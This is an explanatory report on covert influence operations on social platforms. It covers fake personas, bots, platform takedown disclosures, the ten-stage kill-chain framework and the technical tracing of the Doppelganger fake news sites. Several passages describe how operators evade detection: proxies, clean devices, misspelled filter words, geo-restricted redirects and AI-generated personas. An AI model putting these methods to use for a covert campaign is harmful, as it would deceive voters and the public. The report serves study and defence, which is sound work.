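# Influence operations on social platforms: false news, paid trolls and automation

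## What influence operations are and how they become known

An influence operation is an organised effort to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. On social platforms, these operations most often combine false news, people paid to post under invented names, and accounts run by software. Governments, political groups and commercial firms run them, both at home and abroad.

An invented example shows how false news, paid trolls and automation can be combined. A coastal country is about to vote on leasing its largest port to a foreign company. A six-week-old website with no reporters, the *Harbour Courier*, publishes an article claiming that the leader of the "no" campaign took bribes, and illustrates it with a forged bank statement. Within the hour, one employee in a rented office abroad is staging an argument about the article in local Facebook groups, posing as a retired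 docker, a young economist and a mother of two. The docker is furious, while the economist asks everyone to stay calm but says the bank statement looks real. Meanwhile, four hundred automated accounts like and share the posts, which pushes the argument up other people's feeds. By evening, real residents have joined in, and some share the article because they believe it.

The article is false news, and the *Courier* is a false front, meaning an invented outlet, institute or group that lends an operation credibility. The docker, the economist and the mother are fake personas, and the employee who writes them is a paid troll. The automated accounts are bots, and their likes and shares are amplification, which is activity that makes a post more visible or makes it seem more popular. The residents fit none of these categories, but by evening they are doing much of the distribution.

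Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes an Iranian network that divided the work between two tiers of accounts. "Creators" produced the posts and had detailed biographies, such as that of an American political scientist with a PhD or an Albanian satirical cartoonist. A larger group of "amplifier" accounts, with less detailed profiles, liked, shared and commented on the posts to make the creators look popular.

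### What the terms mean

False news is fabricated or falsified material presented as journalism, either on an invented outlet or on a copy of a real newspaper's site. It differs from honest error in its intent. Whoever forged the bank statement meant to deceive, unlike a reporter who gets a casualty figure wrong and corrects it the next day. In *Information Operations and Facebook*, a white paper from Facebook's security staff, Weedon, Nuland and Stamos (2017) drew a similar line between disinformation, which people spread on purpose, and misinformation, which they spread without meaning to mislead. The resident who shares the *Courier* article in good faith is spreading misinformation, even though the same text was disinformation an hour earlier.

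Plenty of false news has no influence operation behind it. Gleicher, in *Inauthentic Behavior Report*, described people in 2020 who used American political quarrels to draw readers to sites full of adverts or merchandise. They were after money, though at first glance they could pass for political operatives.

An influence operation can also do without false news. In *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (October 2019), Gleicher, then Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, wrote that most of what these campaigns share is not provably false and would be acceptable political talk if real supporters posted it. *Paths to Influence* (Linvill and Warren, 2023) describes an example from around the 2016 US election. The Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Russian company that paid people to post under false identities, ran at least 55 Twitter accounts posing as news feeds, most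 of them for particular American cities. Almost all their posts were real stories from local outlets, so fact-checking each post would have turned up little. The operators manipulated readers through selection, sharing stories that made the world look dangerous, especially for vulnerable minorities, far more often than the original outlets did.

The word "troll" is confusing because in everyday use it means someone who provokes or abuses strangers online, usually for fun. Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018), in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, call the concept of a "troll farm" imprecise partly because it differs from trolling as internet scholars understand it. A paid troll is a person who posts for money under one or more false identities, and need not be rude. The economist in the port example is polite, and the fake accounts in a Pakistani network that Meta removed praised Balochi culture to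 win over readers in Balochistan. An unpaid abusive user with a real grievance belongs under organic hostility, which covers attacks by real people acting on their own motives, even when hundreds of them attack the same target at once. Distinguishing such a crowd from a hired one is a separate research problem.

An account is a bot if software largely controls its posting, and it has a fake persona if the person it presents does not exist. An account that posts hourly weather readings under the name of a weather station is a bot without a fake persona, while the retired docker is a fake persona whose posts are all written by a human. Some accounts are both. Others switch between a human operator and software, and *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025) calls these "cyborgs". Gorwa and Guilbeault show that loose use of the word "bot" has caused much trouble. Writers have applied it to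 search-engine crawlers, customer-service chat programs, hijacked computers that send spam, and the scripts that tidy Wikipedia. Articles about political manipulation often open with the claim that bots produce more than half of all web traffic, but most of that bot traffic comes from crawlers and similar programs that don't interact with anyone on social platforms.

In 2017 Weedon and colleagues reported that people, not software, drove most of the false amplification they had seen in influence operations on Facebook. They reasoned that many of the actions needed language skills and a basic grasp of politics in the target country. They added that some organisers gave their staff outlines to follow, so human work could look automated. The finding may still hold for 2017, but fluent, relevant writing no longer shows that a person wrote it. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026)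 describes an Israel-based operation whose automated accounts used AI to write comments that fitted the posts they replied to.

Astroturfing, named after a brand of artificial grass, is centrally directed activity presented as spontaneous support from ordinary people. Weedon and colleagues observed that a group may begin with fake accounts and become self-sustaining once real participants join. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior*, the IRA's groups on Black Lives Matter and other subjects filled up with posts from users who sincerely cared about the cause.

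### Where the boundary runs

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to shape opinion or political outcomes "without revealing the true identity or intentions of the actors behind them". By contrast, when a state broadcaster publishes under its own name or a political advert names its sponsor, viewers can find out who is speaking, even if the content is slanted or dishonest. Adverts can still be part of a covert operation if the buyer hides their identity. Before Hungary's 2026 election, Meta found a Russian network whose pages posed as local media and ran undeclared political adverts for fabricated news sites.

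Facebook at one point defined influence operations more broadly, as coordinated efforts to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal, and included open, state-controlled media campaigns. The objection in the Columbia Journalism Review was that many posts in ordinary private groups, on anything from politics to fitness, would fit that description. Making concealment part of the definition removes most of that problem, but it excludes open propaganda, which may reach far more people.

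Meta's enforcement category, coordinated inauthentic behaviour (CIB), is also based on concealment. It covers networks of accounts that work together to mislead people using false identities, regardless of what they post and whether they are foreign or domestic. Meta can therefore remove an accurate post along with the rest of a network. CIB applies only to Meta's services, so it does not cover an operation run entirely on Telegram, however deceptive.

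### Clients and operators

The client wants a particular outcome and pays an operator to do the posting. In the port example, the client could be a foreign government, the party campaigning for "yes" or the company that wants the lease, and the posts might look much the same in each case. The employee writing the docker's lines may not know who the client is.

Sometimes the client and the operator belong to the same institution. Meta attributed the Balochistan network to the public relations wing of the Pakistani military. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations.

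Other operations hire contractors. Brookings' *How disinformation evolved in 2020* noted that political actors were outsourcing more of their disinformation work. Meta names the Social Design Agency, a Russian IT and public relations company, as one of the actors behind Doppelganger, a long-running campaign that relies on copies of other websites. It found that Doppelganger and a network run by ANO Dialog, an organisation that Moscow's city government founded, had both used the same contractor. Meta also found that a network in France and Spain, which pushed pro-Russian messages in France and several African countries, was run by foreign freelancers who were probably working for Russian individuals who wanted to hide its origin.

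Meta assessed that the Israel-based operation with the automated commenters was for hire and probably served several clients. It posted partisan material in Togo and Gabon and anti-government messages in Iran and Angola, and it ran anti-Muslim campaigns in France, Britain and Australia. There was probably no single ideology behind the accounts.

These layers complicate attribution, the judgement about who ran or paid for an operation, because investigators can be confident about one layer without knowing about the next. OpenAI traced promotion of the "International Burke Institute", a supposed expert community with an address in Israel, to ChatGPT users who very likely worked from Russia. It also found signs that a handful of real people in Israel had represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, but said it could not determine how those people, the institute and the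 ChatGPT users were connected. A statement that an operation "originated in" a country usually refers to where the operators were, and is less informative about who commissioned them.

### From the Internet Research Agency to generative AI

Political automation on social platforms is older than the famous cases. Gorwa and Guilbeault point to a 2010 special election in Massachusetts, when a small network of automated accounts smeared a candidate on Twitter. A year later, in Russia, bots flooded the hashtags activists were using to discuss the presidential election.

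The IRA made influence operations widely known. It first targeted Russians and Russian-speakers in Ukraine, and its tweets in Russian outnumbered those in English from 2012 to 2016, according to the researcher Ben Nimmo, whose analysis Segal (2018) summarised in *Cyber Week Review*. A *New York Times* investigation brought the company to prominence in 2015, and its activity around the 2016 US election made it notorious. Linvill and Warren judged that it or a successor was still at work in the summer of 2023.

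Platforms began disclosing influence operations regularly in 2017. In April of that year, Weedon and colleagues declined to say who had sponsored the operations they saw during the American election, but noted that Facebook's data did not contradict the US government's attribution. By September, Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, had published the first entry in its list of threat disruptions. Meta's *Q1 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) dates the company's public threat reporting from its 2017 findings about an IRA-linked operation. Platforms came to announce takedowns routinely, each removing a whole network of linked accounts. Brookings counted 147 takedowns announced by Facebook and Twitter between 2018 and 2020.

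Twitter went further and released the posts themselves. On 17 October 2018 it opened an archive of 10 million tweets from 3,841 accounts that it tied to the IRA and 770 that may have operated from Iran, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Twitter shares millions of tweets linked to Russia and Iran* (2018). More than nine million of the tweets came from the Russian set, according to *#TrollTracker*, an analysis by the Atlantic Council's DFRLab. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Detect Influence Campaigns in Social Media* (2023) reports that the archive eventually grew to more than 141 datasets, with operators in 21 countries. Its tweets run from 2008 to 2021, before generative AI became common.

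OpenAI announced its first removals of influence operations in May 2024, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI removes influence operations tied to Russia, China and Israel* (2024). In its August 2026 report, Meta called AI-generated content a "near-standard component" of influence operations and said it had identified some generative AI in every CIB network it described. That could mean anything from a single synthetic profile photo to automated systems that produce text and video. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that operations still typically combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts.

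### Where the evidence comes from

Platforms hold technical traces and advertising records that outsiders cannot see, and they publish part of what they find when they remove a network. Meta acknowledges that it can see only what happens on its own services. Journalists and research groups can follow an operation's websites and front organizations elsewhere. GLOBSEC, a Slovak think tank, drew attention to a fictitious polling institute aimed at Moldova before Meta reported on the network behind it. Court files and leaked documents can reveal an operation's staffing and instructions. Undercover reporters and researchers who make test purchases learn what the commercial market sells and at what price. Archives preserve what the accounts posted, and researchers use statistical analysis of platform data to look for automation and coordination. They use surveys and experiments to study a campaign's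 effect on people's beliefs or actions, which is distinct from its reach, the number of real people who saw it.

All of this evidence concerns operations that somebody discovered. Nobody knows how many went undiscovered, so nobody can calculate what share gets caught, and there is little reason to think the caught ones are typical. Linvill and Warren's economic model of influence operations predicts that operators will use cheap inputs, such as simple bots and recycled text, when they want only a little influence, and costlier human-made material when the stakes are higher. Facebook's systems were also checking for repeated posts and abnormal volume in 2017. If both points hold, the record over-represents cheap and careless operations. If the employee in the port example had used three carefully maintained personas and no bots, the quarrel over the bank statement might have passed for an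 ordinary local dispute.

Discoveries also cluster around places and actors that investigators already watch. Meta found the Iranian network of creators and amplifiers during an internal investigation into suspected activity in the region. It found the Burke Institute accounts after OpenAI shared information, and the Pakistani investigation also began with material from another company. A country that appears often among known operations may run more of them than others, or may get more scrutiny.

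It is harder to tell whether known campaigns overstate or understate the typical reach of influence operations. Meta's systems caught the Iranian network before it had built a real audience, which partly explains its negligible engagement. The small audiences of removed networks are therefore weak evidence that networks left running stay small. But journalists and platforms also have more chances to notice a campaign with a large audience, which would make undiscovered campaigns smaller on average than known ones.

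## What platforms report when they remove networks

Meta, Google and X all publish something about the networks they remove, but they disclose very different amounts. Meta gives the most detail.

### From a lead to a removal

Takedowns begin with leads, which come from a platform's own staff or from outside. Meta found the Iranian creators and amplifiers while its staff were already looking into suspicious activity in the region. Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) credits Meta with a lead on websites that supported a Hungarian candidate, and DFRLab with leads on pro-Russian sites in Bulgarian and Romanian. Governments also pass on lists of accounts. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) for the first half of the year, published in March, says the company runs its own investigation before it acts on anyone else's lead.

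Investigators start from the suspicious accounts and look for others that the same people control. Some of the evidence is technical, such as a shared device or internet address. To avoid leaving such traces, operators connect through proxy servers in the country they are pretending to live in, use "clean" devices and register with local phone numbers. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) for the second half of the year, published in August, describes an Iranian network that targeted Azerbaijan and gave each of its media brands separate operators and devices. Presumably this was meant to prevent an investigator who found one brand from automatically finding the rest.

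Behaviour is harder to disguise, because the accounts have to act together to be of any use. Before Hungary's 2026 election, Russian operators set up Pages, some months ahead, and filled them with legitimate news. Just before the campaign, they renamed the Pages all at once. A pro-Ukrainian network posted identical messages from different accounts in very quick succession. Real campaigners also coordinate their posts, so neither pattern alone would be enough to show that a network is fake, and Meta considers behaviour together with the technical evidence.

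When Meta finds a network, it removes the linked accounts, Pages, groups and any adverts. It may also alert other companies. After it found a Russian network posing as grassroots news sources in Angola, Ghana, Kenya and South Africa, it told OpenAI, which found and removed the same network on its own services.

After a removal, software and staff watch for the operators, who often come back. "Disruption displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them," Meta wrote in August.

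### What the reports include

For each network, Meta states how many accounts, Pages and groups it removed, how many accounts followed them, and how much the operators spent on adverts and in which currencies. It names the network's country of origin and the countries the network targeted, and summarises the operators' methods and themes. Occasionally it names an operator and says how sure it is. For example, it attributed one large network "with high confidence" to Ruposters, a Moscow news aggregator with a history of government-related contracts. More often it reports only that the network was linked to individuals in a particular country.

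The reports give little evidence for these attributions. In the Iranian case, Meta says that its investigation "identified signals that linked the activity to individuals in Iran", but doesn't describe the signals. Meta has good reason to withhold the details, since operators would read them and adapt, but readers must then take the attribution on trust. Meta also posts technical indicators on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and vetted researchers can study the removed posts in its Influence Operations Research Archive.

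Meta gives follower numbers but no view counts, so it is hard to tell how many people saw the posts. It also describes only the networks it acted on, so outsiders cannot compare them with those it investigated but left alone. That comparison would be the obvious way to check whether Meta treats friendly and hostile governments alike.

The reports have also become less frequent. Meta's list of its disclosures shows individual announcements in 2018 and 2019, monthly reports from early 2020 to the start of 2022, quarterly reports until May 2025, and roughly half-yearly ones since. Their labels can be misleading, as the report for the "first half" of 2026 covers networks that Meta removed in the last quarter of 2025. Meta published it on 11 March, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), so a network could have been gone for five months before the public heard of it.

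Meta says it aims to report comprehensively on networks engaged in coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB), while it covers scams and drug dealing only through selected cases. However, the introduction to its March report lists six summaries of smaller operations, and the report contains only four.

### An Iranian network, stage by stage

Meta organises its account of the Iranian network with a framework called the Online Operations Kill Chain. In computer security, a kill chain is the sequence of steps in an attack, and defenders have a chance to stop it at each step. Nimmo and Hutchins (2023) adapted the idea to influence operations, scams, espionage and other abuse in *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*, drawing on cases Meta's threat intelligence teams handled.

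A footnote in Meta's March report mentions nine phases, but the 2023 paper has ten:

1. Acquiring assets, such as email addresses, accounts, websites or an office.
2. Disguising assets, for example with a stolen photograph or a false biography.
3. Gathering information about targets and trending topics.
4. Coordinating and planning the work.
5. Testing platform defences, to learn which posts get caught.
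6. Evading detection, for instance by misspelling words that a filter looks for.
7. Indiscriminate engagement, which means posting without any real attempt to reach a particular audience.
8. Targeted engagement, such as adverts, hashtags or replies aimed at chosen people.
9. Compromising assets, by taking over other people's accounts or information.
10. Enabling longevity, meaning steps to survive a takedown or return after one.

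An operation need not go through all ten stages. The framework covers only what investigators can observe or show with high confidence, so a missing stage may have happened out of sight. Meta lists activity under four stages for the Iranian case. It lists none under planning, although the operators must have done some.

Meta believes the operation began on X in 2024, with dozens of fake personas posing as American residents and sharing one another's posts, and later expanded to Instagram. When Meta removed the network, it had 8 Facebook accounts, 2 Pages and 294 Instagram accounts. Most of its content was for English speakers in the United States, though a smaller and earlier part was in Arabic and aimed at Iraq. Meta describes the network as "caught in its infancy", which is a fair description of the Instagram accounts but less so of the whole operation.

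The operators put most of their effort into disguising the creators, giving each a biography and several AI-generated pictures. They also invented a media brand, "Insighted 360", and mixed the posts they wanted people to see with general news and non-political material.

To reach an audience, the creators reshared posts from prominent, genuine pro-Palestinian accounts, added their own captions and tagged the original authors. Meta thinks they wanted to look legitimate and to get reposts from real influencers. A single repost from a well-known activist could have shown a creator's account to more people than all the amplifiers combined. The amplifiers meanwhile filled the comments so that visitors would see apparent agreement.

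Meta classes all of this activity as targeted engagement, but Nimmo and Hutchins would divide it. They would count tagging a real activist as targeted. They class fake accounts commenting on other fake accounts as indiscriminate if none of them has authentic followers, because the comments then have no audience outside the operation. Whether the amplifiers' work was targeted therefore depends on whether the creators had authentic followers.

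About 41,000 accounts followed one or more of the Instagram accounts, and about 15 followed the two Pages. The network Meta removed had only about 300 accounts, so nearly all of those followers came from outside it. Meta does not say whether they were interested Americans, bought followers or a mixture. The network's negligible engagement makes it unlikely that it had 41,000 attentive readers. The network spent nothing on adverts.

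After the takedown, the operators tried to return with much cruder accounts. They gave up on elaborate personas and original posts and did almost nothing but comment. One group of new accounts tried to enter conversations about protests and government crackdowns inside Iran. Another group used American personas and stayed largely dormant, and Meta thinks the operators were keeping it in reserve. Automated systems caught some of the new accounts, and staff removed the rest.

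Other operators have been more open about coming back. When Twitter removed one persona belonging to Spamouflage, a Chinese operation, the operators acquired existing accounts, gave them the persona's name and picture, and announced, "This is my new account." Nimmo and Hutchins suggest treating a returning operation as new only if it has changed most of its methods for acquiring and disguising assets. The second Iranian effort abandoned the old style of disguise and partly switched to a different country's audience, so it could arguably count as new, but Meta treats it as the same operation's attempt to survive. Decisions like this affect how many networks are counted in the totals.

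### Totals and contrasting cases

The coordinated inauthentic behavior networks that Meta had reported by August 2026 targeted at least 135 countries and originated in 81. The United States was the most frequent target, followed by Ukraine and France. Russia was the most frequent origin, with 53 networks, followed by Iran with 41 and China with 14.

Russia, Iran and China account for 108 of the "hundreds" of networks Meta says it has disrupted. If "hundreds" means at least two hundred, these three countries produced at most slightly more than half. The rest came from the other 78 countries of origin, and some of those networks targeted people in the operators' own countries.

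The networks differ greatly in size and following. In the table, "March" and "August" are Meta's two 2026 reports, and the follower figures are Meta's rounded estimates.

| Network | Facebook accounts | Pages | Instagram accounts | Followers | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, posing as Americans (March) | 8 | 2 | 294 | 15 on Pages, 41,000 on Instagram | None |
| Pakistani military, domestic (March) | 23 | 8 | 14 | 64,000 on Pages, 5,000 on Instagram | $3,000 |
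| Ruposters, Russia, in about 20 countries (March) | 52 | 134 | 35 | 238,000 on Pages, 36,000 on Instagram | $49,000 |
| China, posing as Taiwanese (March) | 154 | 23 | 1 | 93,000 on Pages | $15,000 |
| Ukraine and Bulgaria, pro-Ukrainian (August) | 72 | 0 | 16 | 500 on Instagram | None reported |
| Iran, posing as Americans (August) | 4 | 0 | 31 | 79,400 on Instagram | None reported |

Of the two Iranian networks aimed at Americans, the one in the March report had more than nine times as many Instagram accounts, but the one in the August report had nearly twice as many followers. The August network invented activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as Atlanta and San Diego to front its political meme accounts. These personas tagged real journalists and politicians and proposed collaborations. Memes may attract more followers than the opinions of an unknown political scientist,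 although the follower figures don't establish that the extra followers were real people.

The Pakistani network had only 45 accounts and Pages. Its main brand was a blog called *The Balochistan Diaries*, with a website and accounts on X and YouTube. Fake accounts ran the Pages and placed adverts. They used Balochi names and stolen photographs of people in regional dress, which made messages from the army's public relations wing look like the views of local residents. The audience was people in Balochistan, so the army was covertly addressing its own country's citizens.

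In the Chinese case, the operators presented Pages such as *Taiwan Gossip Net* as the work of Taiwanese volunteers and invited readers to send in anonymous complaints about public affairs, which could give the operation genuine local grievances to publish. They also built an Android app and paid for some of their adverts in Taiwanese dollars.

The pro-Ukrainian network used many of the methods investigators usually associate with Russian campaigns. It used fake local news sites for several European countries, articles written by language models, and fake journalists with social media accounts to back up their bylines. The articles called for support for Ukraine's military, warned of Russian influence in the European Union and attacked politicians the operators considered pro-Russian. One set of accounts spread links to the articles, and a second set, apparently controlled by a script, posted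 the same messages almost simultaneously. Meta traced the network to a Ukrainian living in Bulgaria. Meta did not attribute the network to the Ukrainian government, and its published evidence would not support doing so.

Western governments have also been involved. In its report for the third quarter of 2022, Meta described a US-based network that spread pro-American messages in the Middle East and Central Asia, and linked it to people associated with the US military. The research company Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory had published an analysis of the campaign that August. The network used fake personas and outlets posing as independent news organizations, much like those in the Russian and Iranian cases.

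### AI-made personas and the methods that catch them

Every network in the August report used generative AI. The most elaborate use was what Meta calls "full-stack synthetic personas", in which AI supplies the supposed speaker's face, biography, written work and videos. The invented experts of the International Burke Institute had all of these.

Video is no longer a reasonable test of whether a person exists, because influence operations can now produce footage of invented people as well as steal photographs. ANO Dialog's network for Armenia's June 2026 election produced videos that matched its personas' profile pictures. One persona, aimed at Armenians in Germany, was Ani, a 25-year-old who supposedly divided her time between Berlin and Yerevan and promised honest opinions. In Pakistan, the operators used AI to create lifelike "journalists" for video interviews, to write in English and Urdu,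 and to pick out potential targets. Meta reported that forensic analysis could still identify AI video in most of the cases it reviewed, though ordinary viewers do not analyze short clips this way.

AI also helps with routine work. The Israel-based operation for hire, for instance, used it to write tailored comments instead of pasting the same sentence under hundreds of posts, which is one of the older clues that accounts are coordinated.

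Meta nevertheless maintains that behavioural detection "remain[s] effective". It found the networks through behaviour, technical traces and the connections between accounts, which better writing does little to hide. The operator of a persona with a flawless biography still has to log in from somewhere, and if the persona likes the same posts as other accounts in the network, that pattern is visible.

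The argument is plausible, but the removed networks are poor evidence for it, because a network that used AI well enough to escape Meta's methods would not appear in the report. A better test would be to take networks that others discovered and count how many Meta had already found. Meta does not publish that figure.

AI has also changed what counts as suspicious. In a hypothetical case from 2023, Nimmo and Hutchins showed how investigators might use the combination of a certain type of AI-generated portrait and an unusual email provider to find fake accounts before they posted anything. A synthetic face is a weaker clue when many ordinary users also have AI-generated images on their profiles. Meta expects the contest between platforms and influence operations to depend less on the quality of the content and more on scale and how fast each side adapts.

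### How Google and X compare

Google publishes short entries, each giving the number of YouTube channels it terminated, the languages they used and whom they supported or criticised. It usually names a country of origin, but many entries have none. The entries omit channel names, subscriber and view counts, and any description of the deception. In an entry from June 2026, Google reported that 45 channels had posted in Indonesian in support of Indonesia, with little other detail.

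The bulletins are still valuable because they are so extensive. The entries in Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q1 2026* (2026) add up to about 15,700 channels, and the entries for the second quarter add up to about 18,500. A single China-linked network that posted about Chinese and American foreign affairs accounted for 5,952 channels in the first quarter and 9,173 in the second.

Domestic politics is more prominent in Google's reports than in Meta's ranking of countries. Apart from that Chinese network's 5,090 channels in May, the largest entry in either quarter covers 2,854 channels linked to Indonesia that supported the Indonesian government. Networks in India backed Indian parties month after month. In March Google removed 206 channels linked to the United States that criticised the US government and 88 that supported it. It also removed 239 channels linked to Ukraine that supported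 Ukraine. In June it removed 45 channels linked to Denmark that praised the European Union. Google does not say that governments ran any of these.

X discloses less. In October 2026, three weeks before the US midterm elections, it said it had suspended 13,000 accounts over alleged influence operations involving Iran, China and Russia, as Sunil reported in *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations* (2026). The company said the accounts had posted and amplified political content about candidates and public figures "across the political spectrum", but did not say how many it linked to each country. When it was called Twitter, the platform publicly released millions of posts from such accounts.

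About two weeks later, Graphika reported that Spamouflage accounts were posing as American voters on X, according to ABC News' *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026). X's earlier large suspension had not cleared the platform of such accounts. X may have missed these ones, or the operators may have created replacements.

### The Taiwanese accounts on Threads

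In November 2026 two sides gave sharply different descriptions of what may have been the same accounts. Before local elections on 28 November, Taiwanese officials reported nearly 2,700 accounts on Threads, Meta's text-based platform, as a suspected Chinese campaign. The figures here come from *Meta removes thousands of accounts flagged by Taiwan in China influence probe*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Almost all the accounts were less than four months old. One government report sorted 2,400 of them into 27 clusters with similar Chinese names followed by different numbers, which suggests that someone created them in batches. About three-quarters listed China as their location.

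Officials described a gradual approach. An account would pose as an ordinary Taiwanese user interested in a topic such as fortune-telling, then criticise the government and the candidates, and finally claim to be too disappointed in the ruling party to vote.

Meta removed the accounts, many of which its own systems had already disabled. A spokesperson called them "low-quality fake accounts" and said none had posted about the election and most had no followers.

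Both descriptions could be partly right. The officials may have observed this behaviour in some accounts and inferred that others with similar names belonged to the same campaign. An operator who creates accounts in bulk can also leave many of them idle until needed, or lose them before they post anything. But the two descriptions cannot both support the claim that 2,700 accounts were actively trying to persuade Taiwanese voters. The reported locations raise further doubt, since a profile that lists China as its location is an unconvincing imitation of a Taiwanese voter's.

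Other Threads accounts clearly did post about politics. On 4 December, CNA's *Suspected China-linked Threads accounts targeted Taiwan polls with thousands of posts* (2026) reported on research by Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese group, into accounts that mostly criticised the ruling Democratic Progressive Party. Posts from 100 of them had drawn more than 25 million views. Taiwan has about 23 million people, so the total must include repeat views or viewers elsewhere. Even so, 100 accounts with that many views deserve more attention than 2,000 with no followers. The coverage does not show that the suspected accounts were among those Meta had removed.

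### Why the counts mislead

If a platform had removed the accounts in the port example, it could have announced a takedown of 403 fake accounts. Of these, 400 were bots that had never written a word. The other three, the docker, the economist and the mother, started the quarrel but would make up less than one per cent of the total.

In August 2026, X said it had found a bot farm of 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, as Nitzberg reported in *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* (2026). Only 200 of them, or one in a thousand, were posting in ways that could manipulate debate about American AI and energy policy. Readers need the smaller number to judge interference in that debate, but they are much more likely to remember the larger one.

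Totals from different platforms do not measure the same thing, because the companies set different thresholds and investigate in different ways. The networks for which Meta gives figures in its August report had about 1,700 Facebook and Instagram accounts in total, almost three-quarters of them from an Israel-based operation. Google removed more than ten times as many YouTube channels in a single quarter, but this does not mean that YouTube had ten times as many covert operations.

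The reported numbers also depend on how a platform classifies accounts. In the fraud section of the same report, Meta describes about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to keep until they looked old enough to be useful. If Meta had linked some of them to a political customer, it might have counted those under CIB.

A rising count of removals does not show that there are more operations. Google removed 1,096 channels from the China-linked network in March, 1,763 in April, 5,090 in May and 2,320 in June. The operators may have been busier in May, or Google may have improved its detection or worked through a backlog. Google's bulletins don't give enough information to tell which. To estimate how common fake accounts are, a platform would need to check a random sample of all its accounts and know how many fakes its checks miss.

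Follower numbers come closer to describing an audience, but operators can buy followers or supply them from their own fake accounts, and Meta does not separate these from real people. Real people may also have followed a Page for something other than its political posts. The network in France and Spain that worked for Russian interests first ran patriotic adverts without political content, partly to get round Meta's rules on political advertising. Once it had an audience, it began showing it political posts. About 184,200 accounts followed its Pages, but nobody outside Meta can tell how many saw a political post or agreed with one.

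The amount an operation spends on advertising doesn't measure what it achieved. The network behind the International Burke Institute spent about $6,400 on adverts and had roughly 200 followers on its Pages and another 200 on Instagram. Meta says its systems usually block Doppelganger's adverts before anyone sees them.

Operators can exploit people's fascination with the number of fake accounts. Shortly before the 2018 US midterm elections, the Internet Research Agency lost about a hundred Instagram accounts in a takedown. It responded by claiming that these were only a small part of its operation and that it had already swung the result. Nimmo and Hutchins, who call this tactic "perception hacking", say the claim was false and met with ridicule. The tactic can work only on people who judge operators' power by the number of fake accounts they run.

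## Outside investigations of fabricated news sites and false fronts

Fake accounts often link to websites, and much of a website's history is public. Journalists, non-profit groups and security companies use that history to try to trace who published the articles these accounts share. Other people can repeat many of the steps, but they can't do the same with Meta's investigations, which rely on private signals.

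### Tracing a false article

The best-documented case is Doppelganger, the Russian campaign that copies real news sites. In August 2022 the German news site T-Online reported on fake articles that carried the names of German media. EU DisinfoLab, a Brussels non-profit, investigated further. Alaphilippe, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Doppelganger*, described copies of at least 17 outlets, including Bild, the Guardian and the Italian news agency Ansa. Qurium, a Swedish foundation, did the technical work alongside them and described it in *Under the hood of a Doppelgänger*.

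The web address is the easiest part of a fake news site to check. A copied page can match the original's logo, fonts and layout exactly, and some of the fakes loaded parts from the real newspaper's servers. But nobody else can use the newspaper's own domain name, so the operators bought close imitations. Some kept the name and changed the ending, such as "spiegel" followed by .ltd instead of .de. Others changed a letter, turning "t-online" into "t-onlinl". More than 1,500 endings are on sale, so a publisher can't realistically buy its name under all of them first.

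Public records show when someone bought a domain name and through which seller, but often not who bought it. On 28 June 2022 someone registered domain names imitating those of a French, an Italian and a Ukrainian outlet. Because the targets were in three countries, this was unlikely to be a prank by someone with a grudge against one newspaper.

Qurium next traced the servers that hosted the sites. The first fake sites used Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic between visitors and a website and so hides where the site is hosted. But a secure website needs a digital certificate that names its domain, and some of the hidden servers sent theirs to anyone who connected. Qurium searched for those certificates, found the servers, and then found more fake newspapers on them. It started with five domains and ended with more than 50. In its list, 31 domains also share one pair of Cloudflare name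 servers, which tell a browser where to find a site. This is weaker evidence of a connection, since Cloudflare can assign the same pair to unrelated customers.

Redirects made the false articles hard to find by accident. Anyone who typed in only the domain name landed on the real newspaper, and each false article appeared only at its exact address. The German articles opened only for visitors in Germany. Visitors elsewhere saw "Old Sultan", a fairy tale by the Brothers Grimm, so a moderator in Dublin who clicked on a reported link might not have seen the false article.

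Qurium connected to the pages from Germany and examined their cookies. The cookies came from Keitaro, commercial software that advertisers use to route visitors and count clicks. Each article had its own campaign number, which suggested to Qurium that the operators had to report results to a supervisor or client. That is plausible, but anyone who pays for adverts has reason to count clicks.

Qurium also downloaded 15 videos from different fake sites and found that all their file names followed one pattern. Several videos still listed the files their editors had combined, including some with Russian names and one called "der spiegel logo". The editing computers were set to three time zones, none of them Moscow's. Qurium matched one to the Irkutsk region of Russia, but that time zone also covers China and Western Australia, and anyone can change a computer's clock.

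Sometimes the content connects two sites. In July 2022 a copy of the news agency RBC Ukraine's site carried a question asking readers whether they would rather live in Poland, Ukraine or Russia. Days later, a fake Bild video reported that 68% of Ukrainian respondents had chosen Russia. Alaphilippe and colleagues took this as proof that the operators coordinated the sites. On another fake Bild site, they also found reader polls with results that were in the page's code before anyone voted and added up to 95%.

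Sites linked by their content don't always share technical infrastructure, however. Several of the false articles linked to one imitation of RBC Ukraine that had none of the other sites' technical signatures, so Qurium marked it as an exception. Someone else may have built it.

When a false article carries a real reporter's byline, investigators can contact the reporter, who can quickly confirm that they didn't write it. The publisher can also confirm that it never ran the article. *Disinformation update*, by gnidaproject, describes an example from Storm-1516, the name researchers use for another operation that copies media sites. The operation put a real contributor's name on a false article about Moldova, on a site with the branding of the American magazine *OK!*.

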